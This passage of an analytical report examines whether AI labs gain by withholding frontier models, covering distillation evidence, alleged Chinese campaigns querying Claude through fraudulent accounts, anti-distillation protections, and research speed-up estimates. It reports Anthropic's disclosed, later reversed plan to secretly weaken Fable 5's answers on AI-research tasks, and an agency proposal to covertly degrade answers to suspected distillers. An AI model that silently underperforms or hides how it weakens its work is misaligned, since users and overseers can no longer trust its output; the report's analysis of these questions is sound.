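| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but not on the harder tests. Its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drop in scores at smaller sizes matters less for the developers closest to the frontier, because their own models are very large.

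Epoch AI estimates that distillation let these student models reach their GPQA scores with several times less computing power for initial training, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. It distrusts both figures because they differ so much. For a broader measure, it uses Olmo 3, a fully open model from the nonprofit Ai2, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. It also notes that people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time over GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that Epoch AI assumes OpenAI distilled from GPT-5.

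Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation may let followers use several times less computing power, but calls the evidence weak. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to a little over threefold. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap several times but doesn't close it.

*The Distillation Game* (May 2026) tested how much Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, gains from training on responses from cheaper models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.43%, so nearly all the gain came from seeing the commercial models' working. On MATH, the gain from seeing the working was much smaller, with scores of 12% to 16% with it and 11.25% without it. A model that starts near zero may also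 be learning how to lay out an answer, so the arithmetic result probably overstates what a strong follower would gain.

Three other papers from 2026 suggest that practice teaches small models more than imitation does:

- *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on written-out reasoning, using the same tasks for both. Reinforcement learning did better on every test for a 4-billion-parameter model and on 9 of 11 tests for a 7-billion-parameter one.
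- In *Socratic-Geo* (2026), which used 2,500 geometry problems, reinforcement learning scored 49.11% and distillation 47.37%.
- In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), replacing the teacher that wrote the training tasks made little difference in most tests, though one small model lost 6.4 points on one of them.

These results don't show that followers could do without teachers. The 7-billion-parameter model in *CEDAR-GRPO* was one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so reinforcement learning built on an earlier distillation. The two teachers in *Synthesize and Reward* were both open-weight models of about the same size, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what would happen if followers lost access to a much stronger one.

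Imitation also has a known weakness on long tasks. When a student model makes a mistake, it faces a situation that its teacher's examples never covered, and it hasn't practised recovering. If it has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step, it will complete 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) argues that distillation can therefore bring a follower close to a leader's benchmark scores without giving it the same ability to recover from errors. If so, a follower that relies on distillation is further behind than its scores suggest.

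### What three Chinese labs took from Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) contains the most detailed public figures on large-scale distillation. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

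| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

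MiniMax's behaviour is the best evidence of how withholding a model would affect followers. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to it. MiniMax evidently thought the new model was more useful than the previous one, which it would have had to keep using if Anthropic had held the new one back.

Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures measure how much the labs queried Claude, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accused, and it used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

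Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, tried to estimate distillation's effect from the amount of data involved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, mostly for MiniMax. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thought the total was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Overall, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs could do.

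Lambert also describes distillation as a way to rent computing power. A lab that can't buy enough chips to generate its own training data can pay for answers from a model running on someone else's chips. This may be why labs short of chips evade bans even if their own models could generate much of the same data.

American officials have gone further than Anthropic. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies consider distillation "the core" of the companies' AI strategy, not just a supplement. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they also said the $5.6 million DeepSeek is widely thought to have spent on training excludes the cost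 of distilled data. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

Reuters' sources later disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

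### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the main test of these claims. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced the model, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The September advisory repeated the accusation and said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models for its Kimi series.

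Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. But Anthropic had first put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, before the export order forced it to withdraw the model, so Moonshot could have collected answers during parts of a 37-day period. That is still very short, because even if developers add distilled data late in training, they then need time to filter it and carry out reinforcement learning.

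Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected it, but argued that distillation was common in both China and the US (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

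Lambert argued in a July post on Interconnects that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He credits Moonshot's skill at the same problems that American labs work on. Moonshot says that design changes and better data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning computing power into capability.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks that Fable 5 probably came too late to influence K3, and that it would have cost too much to use as a grader during reinforcement learning. Distilled answers can give a model a start in an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, but much work remains. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

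These are good reasons to doubt that K3 is a copy of Fable, but they're weaker evidence that K3 owes little to American models in general. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of holding 3.4 million exchanges with earlier versions of Claude, and Moonshot would have had plenty of time to use that data. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain includes improvements to its data, some of which could be distilled. K3's high scores don't settle the matter either, because distillation raises benchmark scores more easily than anything else. Moonshot may well have distilled American models on a large scale and gained only modestly from it.

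Lambert's estimate of how much distillation helps open models seems to have fallen during the year. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation from the best closed models probably accounted for a large part of open models' ability to keep up. Even then, he expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning took over more of the training.

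### Losing access to the best teacher

Followers that can't distill a withheld model can still distill the weaker models that labs sell, and these may be good enough. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan published a method that used plans written by GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to teach a smaller model to coordinate programming agents. If a lab trains a cheaper model on its private model's answers and sells it, followers can also gain some of the private model's ability by distilling the cheaper one.

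Followers can also train on data from open-weight models, a source that closed labs can't cut off by withholding their own models. The American startup Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Human experts are another substitute for distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western labs pay experts in maths, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire experts too, and probably distill because it is cheaper and less trouble. The post also argues that followers could do without examples to copy. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. This worked, though less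 efficiently than starting with examples.

The author concludes that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much. Kevin Xu takes a similar view in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which considers what would happen if labs delayed or restricted models like Mythos and Fable. He expects a temporary setback for some labs, and thinks independent labs would suffer more than big technology companies that have their own data. But Moonshot and Z.ai, which have published some of the strongest open-weight models, are both independent, so open-weight models could fall further behind for a while even if most Chinese developers were barely affected.

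### Help with coding and research

Internal-only deployment also stops followers from using the withheld model as a research assistant. How much a follower loses depends on how good its next-best assistant is. As an invented example, suppose the follower's own model makes its research 1.2 times as fast, and the leader's model would have made it 1.3 times as fast. The follower's research is then about 8% slower than it would have been with the leader's model.

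There is much less evidence about this kind of help than about distillation. Anthropic's figures don't separate requests meant to produce training data from requests for ordinary help. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains labs got from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. This suggests followers weren't gaining much from the same models.

Access to the leader's best model could still matter to followers even if distillation becomes less useful. The Zyphra researcher says that the real obstacles in reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks, scoring answers reliably and stopping models from cheating. A follower can't copy that work from a teacher model's answers, but a strong coding assistant, such as the leader's best model, could help it do the work faster.

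### Papers and people

Methods spread whether or not a lab sells its models. For example, academics played a large part in developing Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024 that lets a model handle long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's newest Qwen models were using related designs. Lambert also writes that Silicon Valley researchers commonly discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends after work, and that Chinese labs openly build on one another's published ideas.

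Internal-only deployment does not stop knowledge from spreading through publications and staff. An employee who changes jobs takes the same knowledge along whether or not customers could buy the model. To keep that knowledge from spreading, a lab would also have to stop publishing and prevent its staff from leaving or talking.

Epoch AI doubts that this kind of spillover is enough to offset a tenfold shortage of chips. Leaders also benefit, because they read followers' papers and hire their researchers. A follower that learns a method on the day a leader releases a model still needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy what works.

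### Knowing that it can be done

When one lab makes a breakthrough, everyone else learns that the effort is worth making. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first runner did.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the clearest example. Within seven months of its unveiling in late 2020, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, without access to AlphaFold 2. The team knew the general design but not the details of the architecture or training, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. In the contest that made AlphaFold 2 famous, RoseTTAFold would have scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing power for training.

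Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of them, in September 2024 without revealing its reasoning, and DeepSeek published R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

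DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2 that followers can manage without access to the leader's model, because o1 was on sale. According to Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that it understood the method and didn't only copy the results. But that doesn't show how quickly DeepSeek would have finished R1 without o1's answers.

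Internal-only deployment hides what is possible from rivals only if the lab also keeps quiet about the model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in detail while refusing to sell it, so its rivals learned what was possible without being able to use the model. Rivals would have less idea what to aim for if a model were secret, but employees, leaks and required safety reports could still reveal that it exists.

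### How dependent are followers?

At the low end, distillation gives a strong follower a convenient start, which it could also get from open-weight teachers, human experts and its own reinforcement learning. At the high end, distillation saves the follower up to six times as much computing power as it has. Without distillation, most of a tenfold disadvantage would return.

Suppose that a follower's effective computing power (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year, a rate invented for illustration. Losing a sixfold saving would then add about nine months to the follower's lag, a threefold saving about six months, and a 1.2-fold saving about one month. These figures assume that the follower loses every teacher model. If labs withheld only their newest models, the setback from losing distillation would be smaller, though the follower would also lose the best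 models for research assistance.

The lower half of that range seems more likely for labs such as Moonshot that can already do large-scale reinforcement learning, and the upper half for labs that can't, or that are entering a new field. But the evidence for this is poor. None of these sources compares two frontier-sized models trained with and without a leader's answers. The controlled experiments use models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate combines savings in training data with savings in model size, so the saving in computing power may be different. The strongest claims about dependence come from a competitor and a government that want to restrict Chinese labs, and some of the strongest denials come from people who build open models or distill other companies' models themselves.

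## Can a lab sell a model and stop rivals learning from it?

A lab that sells a model can make it harder for rivals to distill it or use it for their own research, but none of the protections tried so far has fully stopped them. Labs hide the model's reasoning, turn away certain customers, look for suspicious requests and block some kinds of work. These measures also get in the way of customers who aren't building a competing model.

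It is hard to stop rivals distilling a model partly because distillation is an ordinary tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the big American labs, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same technique, so a lab has to work out who is querying its model and why.

### Hiding the reasoning

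Even if a lab hides a model's reasoning from customers, the model may need that reasoning again later in a long conversation. The lab can encrypt the reasoning so that the customer's software stores it without being able to read it, then sends it back with the next request.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, shows how this can hurt customers. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produces. If any other Claude model takes over the conversation, the API drops that reasoning and the new model continues without it.

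Anthropic also refuses requests for a model to repeat its private reasoning in its answer. Developers have long asked models to think in a scratchpad before answering, and that instruction can now trigger a refusal even when the customer is innocent. Anthropic charges for the refused request and doesn't recommend another model to answer it. Customers can still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result.

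It's unclear how much hiding the reasoning slows a distiller. In *The Distillation Game*, seeing a model's reasoning mattered far more for school arithmetic than for competition problems. A lab also can't hide the code a programming agent writes or the commands it runs, because customers need to see them, and these are good training data too. MiniMax's alleged campaign against Claude mainly targeted this kind of programming work.

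In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert suggests another limit on a lab's ability to protect a model it sells. He suspects that reasoning models have a deep tendency to reveal their reasoning, and that a lab could suppress that tendency completely only by making the model much less intelligent. He calls this a hypothesis, and the labs haven't published the evidence that would test it.

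### Contracts, ownership and identity

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Such a term gives a lab grounds to close an account or sue, and it probably deters large American companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations. It is less effective against a foreign company that has already decided to break it.

Labs can also refuse whole groups of customers. Anthropic already didn't sell in China, and in September 2025 it also barred Chinese-controlled companies operating elsewhere. The rule covers any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries. It bars Chinese labs from buying access through foreign subsidiaries, but it also excludes subsidiaries that only want help with accounts or customer service.

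If US agencies are right, the bans haven't kept Chinese labs from using Claude. The Next Web reports their claim that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, well after Anthropic tightened its rules.

Identity checks have the same weakness. An article in Lawfare describes a grey market that gets people in China access to American models despite the checks. Its customers include AI labs, but also professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a good model and have no legal way to buy one. A ban therefore creates many mostly harmless rule-breakers, which makes the few distillers among them harder to find. Honest customers also have to hand over documents, and some will fail the checks or refuse them.

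### Looking for distillers in the traffic

A lab can inspect requests for signs of distillation, such as very large numbers of similar questions. It has to keep records and look for patterns across many accounts, because each account may look normal on its own. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

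This is one reason Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even when customers buy them through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. The requirement is still a drawback for a bank or hospital that doesn't want its supplier to keep any data.

False alarms are a problem because distillers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and that a classifier catches 90% of those requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about eleven of every twelve flagged requests would be honest. Any search for rare behaviour runs into this problem.

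Anthropic hasn't published how many distillers Fable 5's classifier catches. If the White House was right that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, the classifier failed within weeks of Fable's launch.

### Answers that are harder to learn from

Researchers have also tried to change a model's answers so that people can still use them but other models learn less from them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the ones it considers likely. Their method adjusts the score of every candidate token:

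score = log p / τ + λΔ

Here p is the probability the model gives the token, τ controls how random the choice is, and Δ estimates how much training on that token would damage a student model. The chance of picking a token is proportional to e raised to its score. When λ is zero, the model behaves normally. Raising λ makes its text worse for training students, but honest customers may also get worse answers because the model is pushed towards tokens it would not otherwise have chosen.

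The lab doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it has to estimate Δ with a stand-in model. Savani and colleagues found that the damage carried over to other students while the teacher stayed useful. Their experiments used small open-weight models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work against a large developer that filters its data and then runs its own reinforcement learning.

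### Fable 5's limits on AI research

All these measures mainly address distillation. With Fable 5, Anthropic also tried to stop customers from using a model to help with frontier AI research.

The system card that came out with Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 ran to 319 pages, and Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits on page 13. Its examples of restricted work were building the software for a model's initial training, building systems that spread training over many chips, and designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the original wording. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would secretly weaken it in one of three ways:

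- changing the user's prompt
- adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- retraining a small part of the model

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that most of the affected requests would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said its motive was safety. It was concerned about helping less careful developers, and it wrote in the system card that it also worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was uncertain how severe that second risk was.

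Early prototypes of the hidden limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company reports that the version it launched didn't increase these signs of distress. The same system card lists the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other major AI developers. Anthropic itself was planning to degrade some of that research on purpose, though it had disclosed the policy.

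Researchers objected most to the secrecy. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned" and said he couldn't trust Fable 5 with his own work on building models. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for hacking and biology. Others worried that hidden limits would spoil academic tests of the model.

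Late on Wednesday evening, Anthropic apologised in a statement to Wired, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", which Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). From that week, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, and users would see a notice every time. Software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because its terms already ruled out building competing models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop these refusals entirely.

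Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the limits. It said people can probe a visible safeguard to find where it stops working, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It could aim a hidden one more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false alarms. But hiding the limits damaged trust far beyond 0.03% of traffic, because any researcher who got a poor answer would have had to wonder whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

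The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version of the safeguard, and Anthropic removed the figure when it revised the system card on 11 June. The visible version may well catch more requests, since Anthropic had said that hidden safeguards could be narrower.

Anthropic has kept the restriction on its newer models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, lists distributed training, chip design and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips among the blocked tasks. Claude Opus 5 now answers these requests instead. The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger it.

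Ordinary machine learning work can also trigger it. When that happens before the model has produced any output, the customer pays for both the refused request and the replacement model's answer. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It also says that false alarms in this category were rare as of September 2026.

### What a blocked developer loses

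When Fable 5 launched, a developer whose request it blocked got Opus 4.8 instead. These scores from Anthropic's system card give some idea of the difference on programming tasks:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode Diamond (hard tasks with strict quality checks) | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
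| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at the command line) | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

The blocked developer gets much worse results on the hardest tasks. But the replacement model, Opus 4.8, still beat GPT-5.5, which a major competitor was selling, on two of the three tests. None of these tests measures AI research directly.

The Terminal-Bench result also shows that broad safeguards can affect ordinary work. In 20.9% of trials, one of Fable 5's safeguards triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, scored 88%. The system card doesn't identify which safeguards triggered, but those against hacking seem the most likely.

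### Cutting off named rivals

Labs can also refuse to supply a particular competitor. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped working for them in Cursor, a programming tool. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. He expected their productivity to suffer, but thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models. This is some evidence that a rival's best model is a useful research tool, and that losing access to it encourages a lab to build a substitute.

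In August, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was buying Cursor for about $60 billion. According to Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, OpenAI said it didn't trust Musk's companies, citing a data deal that Twitter had ended and xAI's admission that it had used the outputs of OpenAI's models.

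Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. He had an interest in playing down the loss, but losing one supplier would plausibly do little harm to a company that can buy similar models elsewhere. Cursor's customers who preferred OpenAI's models would also lose access to them, although they had no part in the dispute. A joint boycott by several labs would hurt a rival much more, but competition authorities might treat it as collusion.

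### Government action

The US government increasingly treats distillation as a national security issue. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models (WYSU, 2026). He also warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

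The joint advisory of 8 September named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing had directed them.

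The agencies recommended better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies. They also suggested that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for a similar practice that targeted a subject rather than suspicious customers. The Next Web objects that under the agencies' proposal, every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. If few customers are distillers, most of those affected could be innocent.

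China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The Commerce Ministry went further, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the claims groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique, and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

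The comparison with American companies is imperfect because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude. But the ministry is right that developers in both countries rely on the technique, so a general ban would hurt American developers too.

An advisory doesn't ban anything, but The Next Web noted that advisories this specific tend to appear shortly before governments discuss sanctions. The Commerce Ministry complained that the United States had repeatedly threatened sanctions over distillation during 2026. Any sanctions or legislation would have to define which distillation is forbidden, and a loose definition could burden independent developers of open-weight models.

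The nonprofit Ai2 used distillation to train Olmo 3, and the startup Thinking Machines used data from a Chinese open-weight model. If the law made developers prove where all their training data came from, a large closed lab could hire people to do the paperwork, while a small nonprofit might give up. Developers who build on public datasets could also be liable for text that somebody else had collected in breach of a lab's terms. A narrower rule against fraudulent access to closed models would avoid most of these problems, but it would be hard to enforce against companies in China, except by penalising their business abroad.

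### How much of the benefit can a lab keep?

A lab can probably get a modest part of the benefit of withholding a model while still selling it. For distillation, the size of that part depends on how much the lab's protections reduce what a follower gains. Losing a threefold saving completely would set back the hypothetical follower, whose effective computing power grows tenfold a year, by about six months. If the protections only cut that saving from threefold to twofold, the setback would be 12 × log₁₀(3/2), or about two months.

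Two months may still be worth having, because the lab gives up little revenue to get them. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's new safeguards together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The lab would lose more if customers left because of false alarms or lost trust. It would also face more competition from the researchers whom Lambert describes as newly determined to build open models they can control.

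Blocking research help while selling the model is harder. The system card gives four examples of work Mythos 5 did for Anthropic's staff before its release: investigating a new way to steer a model, translating prompts for safety tests, adding a setting to two programming tools and strengthening a system for evaluating AI agents. None clearly falls into a category that Fable 5 blocks, so a rival's engineers could probably get much of the same help from it. A lab could also block general programming, but that is a large part of what its customers pay for.

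The protections also work much better against some rivals than others. An American company or a university will usually obey a contract, and a small developer may not be able to replace an account that a lab closes. The companies that US agencies accuse of distillation have the money and motivation to keep trying. They are also among the leading developers of open-weight models, so the protections are weakest against the rivals a lab most needs to stop if it wants to lengthen its lead over those models.

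## What happens to the lag when withheld models speed up research?

If a lab's private models speed up its research, its lead in capability can multiply while its lead in months hardly changes. A simple calculation with invented research speeds shows how. One unit of capability is what a lab gains in a month without AI help. The leader starts at 6 units and the follower at 0, and until now both have gained one unit a month.

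### Four cases over twelve months

| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| B. The leader withholds | 1 | 0.6 | 18 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| C. The leader speeds up and keeps selling | 3 | 1, then 3 after six months | 42 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
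| D. The leader speeds up and withholds | 3 | 0.6 | 42 | 7.2 | 34.8 | 11.6 |

In case B, the follower loses 40% of its speed because it can no longer learn from the leader's newest models. In case C, the leader's research triples in speed, but the leader's releases let the follower repeat the same path six months later. After a year the follower is at 24, the level the leader reached at month six. In case D, the follower ends the year at 7.2. The leader passed that level 0.4 months into the year (6 + 3 × 0.4), so the lag is 11.6 months.

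Cases A and C have the same lag, but the gap in C is three times as large. The lags in B and D differ by less than a month, but D's gap is more than three times B's. Even if the follower makes no progress, the lag can grow by only one month each month, but there is no such limit on how fast the gap can grow.

A 40% loss is probably too high for a strong follower such as Moonshot, which may gain only modestly from distillation. If the follower in case D loses 10% instead, it ends at 10.8, with a gap of 31.2 and a lag of 10.4 months. If it loses nothing, the gap is still 30. Withholding widens the gap by 16.8 units from case C to case D. The leader's exclusive use of its automated researcher accounts for 12 of those units, and lost distillation accounts for the other 4.8.

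This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that, in case C, a follower that can buy the leader's model gets the leader's full speed-up, however few chips it has. The second is that, in case D, the follower doesn't build its own automated researcher within the year.

### How much has research sped up?

The best-documented speed-up is at Anthropic, which a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

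The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." So Anthropic treats the details of its speed-up, much like a model, as something rivals could use.

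Private models also made the speed-up harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph, found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the earlier pace. On the same graph, two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate.

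A three-week advantage is small. METR's figure measures how much all AI speeds up Anthropic, including models that rivals can buy, so withholding must contribute less than the full speedup. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days (3.5 months) before Fable 5 went on sale. Even if Mythos Preview had caused the whole doubling and rivals had nothing like it, Anthropic's lead would have grown by only 3.5 months of ordinary research.

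A doubling also has a smaller effect in the four-case model. If the leader keeps selling, the gap after a year is 12 and the lag is six months. If it withholds its models and the follower loses 10% of its speed, the gap is 19.2 and the lag is 9.6 months.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

To double overall progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the unredacted report.

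Suppose, as *AI 2027* does, that better algorithms supply half of normal progress and more computing power supplies the rest. If only the algorithms improve faster, by a factor of m, overall progress doubles when:

0.5 + 0.5m = 2, so m = 3

Finding better algorithms takes research labour and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally. If L is labour and C is computing power for experiments, both relative to their normal levels, then:

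m = √(L × C)

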